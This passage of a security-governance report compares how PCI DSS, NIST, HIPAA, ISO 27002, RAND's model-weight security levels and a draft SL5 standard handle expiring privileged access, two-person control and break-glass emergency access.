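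Under PCI DSS requirement 8.2.7, the retailer must enable a third party's remote access account "only during the time period needed", disable it when not in use, and monitor it for unexpected activity. If the database's supplier has a repair to do between two and four on Tuesday, the retailer enables the account at two and disables it at four.

The council explains that round-the-clock access gives intruders an entry point that is always available. The engineer's permanent account has the same weakness, yet it has no such limit. The reason may be that the retailer trains and supervises her and manages her laptop, while it has little control over the vendor's security. That makes the vendor's account riskier, but hers is still a risk.

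The vendor rule covers only remote access, and the council sets no maximum for the "time period needed". Its guidance allows vendors access at all hours if they need it and the retailer documents, justifies and monitors it. PCI DSS similarly allows the use of shared accounts only in exceptional circumstances and for as long as those last.

Companies can depart from the stated requirements of PCI DSS in two ways. A company with a documented technical or business constraint can use compensating controls that sufficiently reduce the risk. A company with mature risk management can use the customized approach, in which it meets a requirement's objective by its own method and the assessor devises the tests. The objective of requirement 7.2.4 is for management to verify periodically that privileges are correct. A company where no administrator's rights last longer than two hours might argue that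 approving each request does this better than a review twice a year. The customized approach could therefore allow just-in-time access to replace the review, though it requires more paperwork.

### Two people for payment keys

PCI DSS requires two people when staff handle an encryption key by hand in cleartext (unencrypted form), for example to generate it, load it into a machine or destroy it. Under requirement 3.7.6, they must use split knowledge and dual control. Companies that store card numbers must make them unreadable, often by encrypting them, and anyone with the key can decrypt them.

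Under split knowledge, two or more custodians each hold one component of a key, and no single component reveals anything about the key. Suppose the key is 4821, though real keys are far longer. The company picks a random number, 9356, as the first component, then calculates a second, 5575, so that adding the two digit by digit without carrying gives the key. A custodian who knows only 9356 still has 10,000 equally likely keys to try. If the company had cut the key in half instead, a custodian who knew "48" would have only 100. For this reason, the PCI Security Standards Council rejects keys that a company has "simply split into two parts".

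Dual control requires at least two people to authenticate the use of a key or carry out the task together, and none of them may have access to another's password, PIN or key. This resembles NIST's AC-3(2), except that PCI DSS requires policies and procedures, which an assessor checks by interviewing staff or watching them work, and doesn't require software to enforce the rule. Software enforcement is hardly necessary if the key components are made properly, because a lone custodian doesn't have enough information to break the rule.

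Some companies use a scheme with three components, any two of which will rebuild the key, so that work can continue when one custodian is ill. The council warns against later giving a custodian a second component, even after taking back the first, because she may remember the first. Because an expiry date can't remove what someone knows, PCI DSS treats the key itself as weakened when a person who knows a component leaves, and has the company consider replacing it. The company can replace the key because it can encrypt the data again with a new one, but an AI developer can't make copied model weights useless in the same way.

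The council says the rule exists because a single person with the whole key could gain unauthorized access to the data. It doesn't explain why an administrator with permanent rights can work alone, but there are plausible reasons. A thief with the key and a stolen backup can decrypt all the backup's card numbers on a home computer, where the retailer has no logs and can't cut off access. Staff also handle cleartext keys rarely enough to schedule two people each time, whereas an engineer may run hundreds of commands in a week. Tradition is another possible reason, since the council refers companies to banking standards on key management, and banks were using two-person control well before computers.

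These reasons explain the difference better than they justify it. If the database automatically decrypts card numbers for authorized accounts, the engineer can read them all without handling the key. Requirement 7.2.6 lets the responsible administrators query stored card data directly, and PCI DSS doesn't require a second person when they do. A retailer could therefore need two people to load a key but only one to copy the data it protects.

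The two-person rule also applies only to manual work with cleartext keys. Many companies avoid this by generating and keeping keys inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses them without revealing them. This is generally safer than having people carry key components. But Requirement 3.7.6 then no longer applies, so whether one administrator can change the device's settings alone depends on how the company has set it up.

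### The four standards compared

| Standard | Must privileged access expire? | Must two people approve? | Who sets the values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | No, though ISO/IEC 27002 recommends rules on expiry | No | The organization |
| SOC 2 | No, unless the company's own commitments or controls include it | No, unless the company's own commitments or controls include it | The company, subject to the auditor's judgement |
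| CIS Controls 8.1 | No, but accounts should close after 45 days of inactivity | No | CIS sets minimum review intervals, and the organization chooses its implementation group |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Only for vendors' remote access and exceptional use of shared accounts | Only for manual work with cleartext keys | The council sets most intervals, and the company decides how long a vendor needs access |

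## Emergency access when normal approval is unavailable

Just-in-time access and dual authorization both depend on a person or system being available to approve requests. If the approval system fails during an outage, the engineer who could fix the problem may be locked out too. Break-glass access gives the engineer another way in, but it defeats dual authorization if one person can use it alone. The US health privacy rule requires an emergency route to patient data, while other standards mostly permit or limit such routes. RAND's highest security level for model weights rules out any alternative route to the keys.

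### An outage that locked up its own repair tools

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes an outage of this kind at Google on 27 September 2012. Google's staff kept shared passwords in an internal password manager. When the transport team emailed thousands of employees that the Wi-Fi password on the company's buses had changed, the rush to look it up overwhelmed the password manager. Its backup copy then failed in the same way. The on-call engineer had no experience of such failures, because the service had run for five years without an outage.

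Restarting the service required a smart card for a hardware security module. Staff couldn't open one of the safes that held these cards, because its combination was in the password manager. They eventually opened it with a power drill, and lost more time because they had put a card in the reader the wrong way round.

Google's problem arose without an attack, because the route for restoring the system depended on the system itself. A PAM tool can create the same problem. If the tool shares an identity system with the database, one failure can block both the engineer's login and the request for emergency rights. The Defense Department's activity 1.4.1 puts emergency accounts under the PAM tool, so its components also need a way to reach those accounts when the tool is down.

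In the same book, Google advises companies not to let access control become a single point of failure for remote access. Emergency credentials shouldn't rely on the usual single sign-on service unless the company has a simpler replacement for it. Google calls short-lived credentials "a time bomb" in a long outage, so emergency credentials need to outlast any outage the company expects, even though a longer life gives a thief more time to use them.

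If a company renews a 30-day credential every 30 days, an outage could begin when the credential has an hour left. Renewing it every 20 days would guarantee at least 10 days of access when an outage begins.

### A break-glass procedure in order

Suppose the identity system at the flood-warning agency fails at two in the morning, while the database shows a false warning. The engineer can't log in to withdraw the warning, and she can't request approval because requests go through the same system.

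The agency has prepared for this with an administrator account that the database checks by itself, without the identity system. The password is long and random, and the only copy is on paper in a sealed, numbered envelope in a safe. Keeping it on paper makes a theft easier to notice because, as the Linux Documentation Project's *Use good passwords* points out, a thief who forces even a locked drawer leaves more obvious signs than someone who breaks in over a network.

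A written rule defines when staff may open the envelope, for example only if normal approval has been unavailable for 15 minutes and public safety is at risk. Without a rule, they might use the emergency account whenever an approver is slow. The engineer writes down the time and her reason, then breaks the seal.

An emergency login immediately alerts the security team. The alert has to travel by a channel that doesn't need the failed identity system, and it should reach someone who can revoke the user's access. Google warns that during an incident the usual chat service may be down or an attacker may be reading it.

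The database disables the emergency account after four hours unless the security team extends the time. It also sends a record of every command to a separate log server that the account can't alter.

After the repair, another employee sets a new password and seals it in a new envelope, because the engineer now knows the old one. If nobody changes the password, she can use the account again as soon as someone re-enables it, without breaking a seal.

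The next day, a reviewer who took no part in the repair compares the log with her stated reason for using emergency access. The reviewer looks for commands unrelated to the false warning, especially any that created accounts. Frequent emergencies are a sign that the normal approval system needs fixing.

Staff have to practise these emergency procedures. Google warns that stress and unfamiliar tools can make break-glass access useless even when the technology works. It recommends compulsory exercises, which a team leader can waive for people who regularly do equivalent work. An exercise might have revealed the locked-up combination and the confusing card reader before the 2012 outage.

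### NIST's three kinds of emergency access

NIST describes emergency accounts, accounts of last resort and overrides, and treats each differently.

AC-2 permits emergency accounts but doesn't require them, and NIST lists them among the account types that organizations may want to prohibit because of the risk. If an organization allows them, the automatic closing rule in AC-2(2) applies.

The account in the envelope existed before the crisis, so it is closer to an account of last resort, which NIST exempts from automatic closing. The exemption makes sense, because an account that closed after a month of disuse would be unavailable in an emergency. But it also allows one of the most powerful accounts on the system to stay open permanently. The agency in the example added the four-hour limit itself.

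The exemption appears in NIST's discussion of AC-2, but AC-2(3) requires organizations to disable inactive accounts and makes no exception. An agency would be wise to record the exemption in its security plan, in case an assessor applies AC-2(3) literally.

NIST's requirement for changing the password is also less strict than the example's. AC-2 requires a process for changing shared credentials when someone leaves the group that uses them, but not after each use. An engineer who had opened the envelope could therefore know a working password until she left the group.

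AC-3(10) requires "an audited override of automated access control mechanisms" under conditions and by roles that the organization specifies. For example, the engineer might keep using her own account but skip the approval step. NIST suggests overrides for threats to human life or to critical missions. The control requires an audit trail, but not an alert, a time limit or a prompt review. An organization could specify "any outage" as the condition and "all administrators" as the roles and still meet the wording. No baseline includes AC-3(10), so it applies only where an organization or an overlay adds it.

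### Health records, ISO/IEC 27002 and payment cards

HIPAA is the US law behind the federal rules on health information privacy and security. Its Security Rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2009), requires hospitals and other covered organizations to have procedures for "obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical safeguards* (2020) applies the same section to their business associates, such as companies that store their records.

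The emergency procedure is a "required" specification, but automatic logoff is only "addressable", so an organization can use an alternative or omit it if it documents why the measure isn't reasonable. Giving emergency access priority suits a hospital, where a doctor may urgently need to check a patient's allergies.

The emergency clause covers access to information, not administrator rights, and it doesn't mention alerts, time limits or later review. A hospital might comply by keeping a read-only copy of its records on a separate computer. The rule also requires a unique identifier for each user, so a shared emergency password would need some other record of who used it.

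HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) proposed changes to the wider rule. A copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates in February 2026, still lists the emergency procedure as required.

Control 8.2 of ISO/IEC 27002, as reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical national edition, *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022), uses "break glass" in a different sense, to mean temporary privileged access for approved changes or activities. This is ordinary just-in-time elevation, which requires approval first. A company that says it follows the ISO "break glass" guidance may therefore have no way to act when its approvers are unavailable.

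PCI DSS requirement 8.2.2 limits emergency access by allowing a company to use shared accounts only in exceptional circumstances. According to WithPCI's *Group, shared, or generic IDs, or other shared authentication credentials*, the company must also document the business reason, get explicit management approval, confirm the user's identity before granting access, and be able to trace every action to one person.

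Management approval is hard to get at two in the morning. A retailer could put a manager on call or approve certain emergencies in advance, though an assessor might not accept advance approval as explicit approval. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Does PCI DSS Requirement 8.2.2 allow users to share authentication credentials?* gives a password vault as an example of technology for "break the glass" access. A vault can record who took the password, but the retailer needs another means of access if the vault fails.

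| Provision | Effect on emergency access | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AC-2 | Permits emergency accounts and accounts of last resort | The organization decides whether to allow emergency accounts |
| NIST AC-2(2) | Limits emergency accounts | Automatic closure after a period the organization sets |
| NIST AC-3(10) | Requires an override, if the organization selects the control | An audit trail, with conditions and roles set by the organization |
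| HIPAA Security Rule | Requires an emergency route to patient data | The organization designs the procedure |
| ISO/IEC 27002, control 8.2 | Recommends temporary access for approved work, not a bypass | Approval, expiry rules and logging |
| PCI DSS 8.2.2 | Permits shared accounts in exceptional circumstances, with limits | Limited time, documented reason, management approval, confirmed identity and traceable actions |

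### RAND's irrecoverable keys

RAND (2024) recommends an "irrecoverable key policy" at SL5 for every key that protects model weights or gives access to them. The developer must have no alternative way to retrieve a key and no system for escalating a request for access. If someone loses the password or security key, "those data are lost forever".

RAND gives no argument for the policy, but the main reason for it is that every recovery route is also an attack route. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of getting past the normal controls in a year, and a 5% chance of tricking a help desk into issuing a replacement key. The chance that at least one works is about 6%. Perfect normal controls would reduce that only to 5%, while removing the recovery route would reduce it to 1%. Making the recovery route stricter might not be enough for SL5, which is meant to withstand the most capable states, because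 they can bribe or threaten the people who run the route.

Ruling out emergency exceptions reduces availability, which RAND accepts openly. At SL5, staff must never breach security policies "even if the system is down", so they couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network to diagnose a critical fault. Columbia University's lecture *Authentication Systems* starts from the opposite position, that "all real services need some way to recover" when people forget passwords or lose devices, though it adds that designers often have to guard against corrupt insiders.

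The harm from losing a key depends on whether the data can be replaced. If Google had permanently lost its smart cards, employees could probably have reset most of the stored passwords with the outside services that used them. An AI developer that lost its only usable copy of a model's weights would have to train the model again. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

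Keeping a second copy under a separate key would help, and RAND's wording doesn't appear to forbid it. If each key has a 1% chance of loss in a year, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is one in 10,000. But a thief could target either key, which could roughly double the risk of theft. For a model dangerous enough to need SL5, that added risk might outweigh the benefit.

An irrecoverable key would be a poor choice for the flood-warning database, where quick corrections matter more than secrecy.

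### Keeping two people in an emergency

If the flood-warning agency requires two people to approve any deletion but lets one on-call engineer open the envelope, a dishonest engineer can delete data alone during an emergency. She may be able to cause the emergency herself by shutting down the approval service. An organization could adopt both AC-3(2) and AC-3(10) and still let one administrator override the two-person rule.

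Requiring two key holders closes this gap. The agency could split the emergency password into two components, as payment companies do with encryption keys, or protect it with a hardware security module that needs two smart cards. Entrust's *Managing card sets and softcards* explains that, with a standard card set, the protected keys work only while the last required card stays in the reader, so the second holder can end their use by removing her card. With a "persistent" set, the keys keep working after she removes it, until the application disconnects from the module.

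Two holders are harder to reach at night than one. If each has a 60% chance of being reachable, the chance of reaching both is 36%. If the agency appoints five holders and any two can open the route, the chance of reaching at least two rises to about 91%, but the number of pairs who could collude rises from one to ten. These figures assume that the holders' absences are unrelated, but a regional power cut might make all five unreachable.

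A more reliable approval system would reduce the need for a bypass. Google aims to remove direct human access to its production systems, and says this requires "resilient multi-party approval systems".

The second holder also has to stay after helping to open the envelope. Otherwise the engineer can run any command alone, just as she could after a colleague approved an ordinary two-hour grant. To preserve dual authorization for each action, the second holder has to approve the commands as the engineer runs them. RAND's SL5 has a related rule for physical security, under which nobody may interact with the system without another trusted, authorized person.

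Immediate alerts and mandatory review help the agency catch misuse and may deter it, but they don't preserve dual authorization if one person can still act alone. They could be enough for the database, because an alert might bring someone in within minutes and the agency can restore a deleted table from a backup. But a review can't undo the copying of exported model weights, so an emergency route to the weights should require two people throughout or not exist.

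## RAND's security levels for AI model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), based largely on interviews with 32 experts, defines five security levels for model weights. Firm limits on privileged access begin at SL3, where nobody should have persistent access to the weights and at least two people should approve changes to sensitive code. The rules at SL5, the strictest level, include irrecoverable keys. RAND doesn't specify how long access may last and mostly refers to CISA's zero trust model for time limits.

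### How RAND built the levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each security level is the protection needed against the class with the same number.

| Class | Rough size of one operation | Typical attackers | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
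| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or one insider | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources | The most capable states, for their top priorities | SL5 |

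RAND then listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. Experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company that had only SL1 protections. The scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). RAND generally places a defence at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for the method the defence is meant to stop.

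This helps explain why second approvers first appear at SL3. Bribing or persuading an employee scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3. Training a spy and getting them hired scores 1 for OC3 and 3 for OC4, so defences against planted employees start at SL4.

The scores are rough, and RAND describes them as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than true averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. Eighteen of the 32 experts worked or had worked at frontier AI organizations, but only two specialized in insider threats. The experts agreed that insiders were a serious risk, but their answers varied widely on bribery, extortion and similar methods, which are the main reason to have a second approver. RAND based the levels on these judgements and on published cases of theft and hacking, and it reports no test of a complete benchmark system against real attackers.

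RAND presents the benchmarks as a starting point for security teams, who may reach the same goals in other ways, and says they are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The benchmarks also don't determine which models need which level. A "requirement" at SL3 is therefore something a system would probably need to stop OC3 attackers.

RAND's levels are still in use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends them to research ideas without replacing them, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes its terminology from them.

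### Restricted and logged access at SL1 and SL2

At SL1, only relevant groups of employees can access the weights, and a log records which account accessed them and when. Employees get their permissions from a few broad roles, such as engineering.

SL2 adds rules for "sensitive interactions". These include direct access to the weights, to code that can reach the weights, and to code or settings that affect the system's security. Only relevant employees may carry them out, though this includes the entire relevant development team. They must work from the internal network or through an encrypted connection to it, and log in with a hardware security key. The system records every sensitive interaction in an append-only log.

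Employees must use the security key for each interaction, or at least whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since they last used it. This time limit applies only to the proof of identity. A researcher who opens the weights at ten o'clock and again at noon must touch her key both times, but nobody has to renew her permission to access them. The rule makes it harder for an intruder on her laptop to open the weights while the key is in her pocket.

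At SL2, RAND also expects the security team to review permissions frequently and remove unnecessary ones, but it does not require permissions to expire on a set date or a second person to approve access. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level. A dishonest member of the development team might therefore copy the weights without anyone else's help, and the log would help only after the copying had happened.

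### Narrower interfaces and fewer people at SL3

SL3 takes away direct read access to the weights in ordinary work. Authorized users have to go through an interface that makes copying difficult, and RAND offers three designs:

- The security team approves a small set of functions that are hard to abuse. A researcher could adjust a model through them, for example, without seeing the weights.
- Users run any code they like on a server that severely limits how much data comes out, for example to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year.
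- Users work freely with the weights on an isolated computer or network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

RAND then caps the number of people with each kind of access. At most 100 may have the output-limited access, 50 may have direct access on an isolated network, and 20 may be able to copy the weights, for a maximum of 170 people. No outside service may have access.

The cap on accounts and the limits on output depend on each other. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of one gigabyte of output a month, with a fixed number of accounts, such as 50. Extracting a one-terabyte model would take one researcher 1,000 months, or about 83 years, but 50 accounts would need only 20 months. RAND warns that a thief could store each weight in only four bits and still have a decent model. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, 50 accounts could then extract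 the model in five months. An intruder who took over the system that manages accounts might control all 50, which is more plausible than 50 dishonest researchers.

These example figures also conflict. For a one-terabyte model, 1% a year is 10 gigabytes, but a single researcher's quota comes to 12 gigabytes. A developer would have to choose between them or set a smaller quota.

SL3 has four further rules on approval and duration:

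- **Full copies.** Several people must approve each authorized copying of the full weights, for example to set up a new data centre. One of them must be a key executive, such as the chief information security officer. They approve a fixed number of copies, which must stay inside the access control system.
- **Code changes.** At least two people must approve updates to sensitive code, and nobody should be able to get round this by forcing a change through or editing the files directly.
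- **Security review.** Sensitive actions can't run immediately, because security staff have to review them first.
- **Persistent access.** No one may have it, and people have to renew their permissions periodically.

The rule on full copies is more useful than NIST's AC-3(2) in one respect, because RAND names the action that matters most instead of letting each organization choose which actions to cover. The rule on code protects the interface, since an engineer who could change it without anyone else's involvement could remove its output limit and take the weights through it.

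### What the wording of SL3 leaves open

RAND sets no interval for renewing permissions, so a developer could require renewal every day or every year, and could have software renew everyone automatically. RAND does give numbers for many other things at SL3, including a two-day deadline for installing critical security updates on personal devices and six months between screenings of employees with access to the weights. A developer might reasonably renew permissions at each screening, which would fit RAND's wording, but someone who stole a researcher's credentials and security key could then have up to six months to use them.

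It is also unclear which actions need two approvers. The detailed rule mentions only "updates to sensitive code", but RAND introduces the rule as one of several protections for all sensitive interactions, including access to the weights, and its summary table lists multi-party authorization the same way. A researcher who wanted to open the weights on the isolated network would need two approvers under the broad reading, while under the narrow one she would need them only to change sensitive code.

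The narrow reading seems better because the sentence about code is the most specific, and RAND would hardly need a separate rule on full copies if every interaction with the weights already needed two approvers. But a developer that relies on the summary table could reach the opposite conclusion in good faith, so two companies could both claim to follow SL3 with quite different rules.

The security review narrows the gap, because it covers "any sensitive actions" and involves a second person under either reading. Taken literally, it would be very slow, since a researcher might touch the weights hundreds of times a day. Security staff can't examine each occasion carefully, so they would probably review her plan for the day instead and let her carry it out alone.

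It is also unclear whether the engineer who writes a code change counts as one of the two approvers. If so, a dishonest engineer has to deceive or recruit only one colleague instead of two.

### A waiting period at SL4

At SL4, RAND adds a minimum delay to the two-approver rule. A minimum time, for example 24 hours, must pass between the proposal of a change to the weight interface's code and its final approval. The delay gives other people time to notice and block a malicious change that an intruder with access to several employees' devices could otherwise propose and approve overnight.

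Unlike an expiry, which sets the latest time something can happen, the delay sets the earliest. It works only if someone reviews the proposed change before the delay ends. A change proposed at 6 p.m. on a Friday could take effect at 6 p.m. on Saturday, before most of the team had seen it, so a developer would need either weekend reviewers or a delay counted in working days. The rule covers only the interface code, so it doesn't delay a researcher's ordinary access.

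SL4 also has a stricter rule for the place where the weights are stored. Guards and digital systems must watch every way in, so that "no single individual or pair of individuals" can enter without further approval or validation. RAND doesn't explain why it mentions pairs, but a state that can plant or recruit one employee may well be able to plant or recruit two. A guard, or perhaps a machine, could make the further check instead of a third colleague.

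Other SL4 measures limit what approvers can allow. The hardware has to restrict total output from the protected area, for example through low-bandwidth cables. RAND suggests capping output at 5% of the weights' size per year across all continuous connections. At that rate, extracting a complete model over the network would take 20 years, even if every approver took part in the theft.

### No one alone at SL5

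At SL5, nobody, including authorized staff, may interact with the system unless accompanied by other trusted, authorized people. Nearly all work has to happen on site because outside connections to the isolated network are only for critical production uses.

The rule appears under physical security and requires a second person to be present, but not to approve anything. A colleague who sat in the room without paying attention to the work would arguably satisfy it, but this would not meet NIST's definition of dual authorization. To meet that definition too, a developer would have to require the second person to understand and approve the commands.

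RAND requires several people to review and approve any information that leaves a completely isolated network. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month, and each storage device may hold no more than 1% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, the permitted transfers could still add up to the size of the whole model in 20 months. The protection therefore depends heavily on reviewers recognizing pieces of the weights in what looks like research data.

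The alternative at SL5 is to keep the weights inside a device, similar to a hardware security module, that could run and adjust the model but could not output the weights. No group of approvers could then authorize an export, so bribing or threatening them would not release the weights. RAND considers this far more robust than its other approaches, but in 2024 it knew of no such device.

### Time limits that come from other standards

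Each level refers to at least one outside standard, and some of the limits on access enter this way.

| Level | Standard it refers to | What the standard adds on privileged access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | CISA's Traditional stage | Permanent access with periodic review |
| SL2 | CISA's Initial stage | Access that expires, with no set period |
| SL3 | CISA's Advanced stage | Access by need and session |
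| SL3 | SP 800-171 | Separation of duties |
| SL3 | CMMC Level 3 | No dual authorization |
| SL4 | CISA's Optimal stage | Automated just-in-time and just-enough access |
| SL4 | FedRAMP High | Limits that depend on the version |
| SL5 | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information | No access period stated by RAND |

SL2 requires permissions to expire only through a line, separate from the rules on weights, that asks the organization to meet CISA's Initial stage. RAND's own access rules at this level don't set any expiry.

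RAND doesn't specify how often permissions should be renewed, but its SL3 reference to the Advanced stage of zero trust maturity partly fills that gap. CMS's *Zero Trust Maturity Model Version 2*, a commentary from the US health insurance agency, places ordinary role-based access at the Traditional or Initial stage and explains that access must be limited "down to the session" to reach Advanced. A developer that renewed permissions every six months would therefore meet RAND's recommendation on renewal but not reach the Advanced stage.

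However, RAND places its references to CISA under a heading on the security of the network and "other (nonweight) sensitive assets". Because of this layout, a developer could argue that session limits apply to its email and source code, while the weights are subject only to the rules in their own section. The argument isn't strong, since the text says that the organization adheres to the stage, and it would be odd to protect the weights less strictly than the email.

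RAND's other references add less than a reader might expect. RAND cited CMMC Level 3 while the Defense Department was still writing it, and the department then left out dual authorization. FedRAMP has been withdrawing most of the fixed values that were in its High baseline in 2024. For SL5, RAND points to specifications for building secure facilities and advises consulting the government about the rest. In all three cases, RAND asks for equivalent protection but doesn't require formal certification or accreditation.

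None of CISA's stages requires a second approver, so the approval rules come mainly from RAND's own text. The two can conflict at SL4, because CISA's Optimal stage calls for automated access decisions while SL4 keeps the human security review from SL3. A developer could automate routine requests and send sensitive ones to people, but RAND doesn't specify which requests need human review.

### How many people should have access

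RAND lists reducing the number of people with access to the weights among its urgent priorities. A simple calculation shows why the number matters. If each person has a 0.1% chance in a given year of helping a thief, willingly or under threat, the chance that at least one does so is about 2% with 20 people, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. (This assumes that the chances are independent.)

The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number is cut drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The SL3 caps of 20 people for the most dangerous ability and 100 for the most restricted one look like a compromise.

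RAND argues that better interfaces can ease the trade-off between security and productivity. A researcher who only needs to adjust a model doesn't need read access to its weights. If the interface prevents copying, the company can let many people do research while very few can copy the weights. This argument is persuasive for routine work, and it implies that the number of people who can copy the weights matters more than the number who use them.

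It is less persuasive for research that examines the weights directly. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) gives full access to the weights, so it doesn't fit any of the three designs. Those researchers would need new tools or a place in the isolated room. The experts also had a "heated debate" about limiting output, which one of the designs relies on. Some considered the limits very useful and nearly painless, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely harm legitimate work.

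### Doubts about SL4 and SL5

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and differed over details at SL3. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, the waiting period and constant supervision are burdens with little benefit. If the second is right, a developer that adopted every SL5 measure could still lose its weights to a determined state.

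The most controversial measures would slow work down, hinder collaboration or change a company's culture. Two-person rules are plausibly among them, since they take up a second employee's time. The experts agreed more about which measures to include than about which ones provide most of the protection, so their views don't show how much security a developer loses by dropping a particular rule.

RAND defines its top level, SL5, more cautiously than the lower levels. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, whereas systems at the lower levels "can likely" stop their attackers. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 could not be achieved at the time and estimated that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. Models that interact with the internet, as most commercial models do, are the hardest to secure to this level.

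Later proposals treat reaching Security Level 5 as an engineering problem that money and government help could solve. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the 2024 study's first-named author, calls for a national programme to reach it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that developers could already use proven technology to build very secure sites for running finished models. Those sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so they would suit national security work better than a public chatbot. They would not protect the weights during training and research.

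## AI-specific drafts built on NIST and RAND

RAND's 2024 security levels describe what would probably stop a given attacker, but a security team has to turn them into controls. A draft standard for Security Level 5 (SL5), written with staff of frontier AI companies, requires a second approver for work on protected models but doesn't require access to them to expire. RAND's 2026 report on research know-how recommends both expiring access and second approvers but doesn't specify how long access may last. NIST is writing SP 800-53 overlays for AI systems, but listed no finished ones in October 2026.

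### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. On its project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group warns that current best practice falls short of SL5. It expects that, on the default path, AI systems will start automating AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the standard in March 2026. They thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, but note that acknowledgement doesn't imply endorsement. They updated the text in June without changing the version number. According to *Lisa Thiergart*, MATS's profile of the group's head, her team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers.

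The draft is an overlay that reprints NIST's text for each control, adds guidance for SL5 and sometimes fills in the blanks NIST leaves. It is deliberately incomplete because Thiergart and colleagues started with measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. They plan to build later versions on government baselines, including FedRAMP High and CNSSI 1253, though the draft cites the 2014 edition of the latter, which has been superseded.

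The draft is not legally or contractually binding by itself. A developer that adopts it accredits its own facilities through its chief security officer or a site security manager. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

The protected systems sit on an "SL5 Network" with no outside connections. Inside it, "Weight Enclaves" hold the weights of the models that the developer has decided need SL5 protection. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and interactive coding is prohibited. The engineer from the earlier examples would therefore have to submit a program for testing and signing instead of opening a coding session next to the weights. This removes a good deal of privileged access but makes the people who can sign code much more powerful.

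### Custodians and second approvers

Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five "sensitivity levels" (SenL-1 to SenL-5) by what they can access. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, while SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights, who go through the deepest vetting, including verified interviews with them and their referees.

The draft includes AC-3(2), NIST's dual authorization control. Developers should apply it especially to operations involving protected models or the cryptographic keys that protect them. At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part in dual authorization for weight operations.

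Requiring at least one of the two approvers to be a custodian makes collusion harder. Suppose 50 people can approve operations and 10 of them are custodians. There are 1,225 possible pairs, but only 445 include a custodian. A spy who recruits two ordinary approvers still can't get an operation approved. Thiergart and colleagues think dual authorization is particularly important because private companies can't vet staff as thoroughly as governments can, so a developer should expect that some custodians might be compromised too.

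However, the draft doesn't fill in NIST's blank, so each developer still chooses which actions need two approvers, as well as which models to protect. "Weight operations" can't mean every use of the weights, since a model uses them every time it answers a question. A developer could reasonably list copying, exporting and deleting weights. Another obvious candidate is moving weights between enclaves on encrypted drives, for which the draft specifies only "appropriate physical safeguards".

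Developers can enforce the rule with split keys or with approval workflows. If two people each hold part of a decryption key, an administrator who tampers with the approval software still can't read the weights. But once the two people combine their parts, one of them may be able to do more than the other agreed to. An approval workflow can check each command separately, but it is only as trustworthy as the software that runs it. For exports, a developer would do well to use both.

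### Two people in every protected area

Every computer on the SL5 Network, and every place from which someone can use it, must be inside a "Red Zone", a physically hardened area. Two authorized people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Everyone except SenL-5 holders needs continuous escort by a SenL-5 holder, who might have to accompany a researcher all day.

Red Zones cover the whole research network, not just the enclaves, so a researcher who writes experiments and never accesses the weights would still need an escort. The draft doesn't limit how many people one custodian may escort or specify whether an escorted researcher counts as the second authorized person.

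A developer with hundreds of researchers would be tempted to clear most of them to SenL-5. That would solve the escort problem but undermine the approval rule, because requiring a custodian adds little protection if nearly everyone is one.

### No expiry for access in the SL5 draft

The draft's intervals are for rescreening staff, every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and for reviewing access agreements, every year. Developers also suspend access when monitoring finds signs of risk. None of these rules ends a permission after a set period, session or task, so a custodian who keeps passing the screenings could hold the same access for years.

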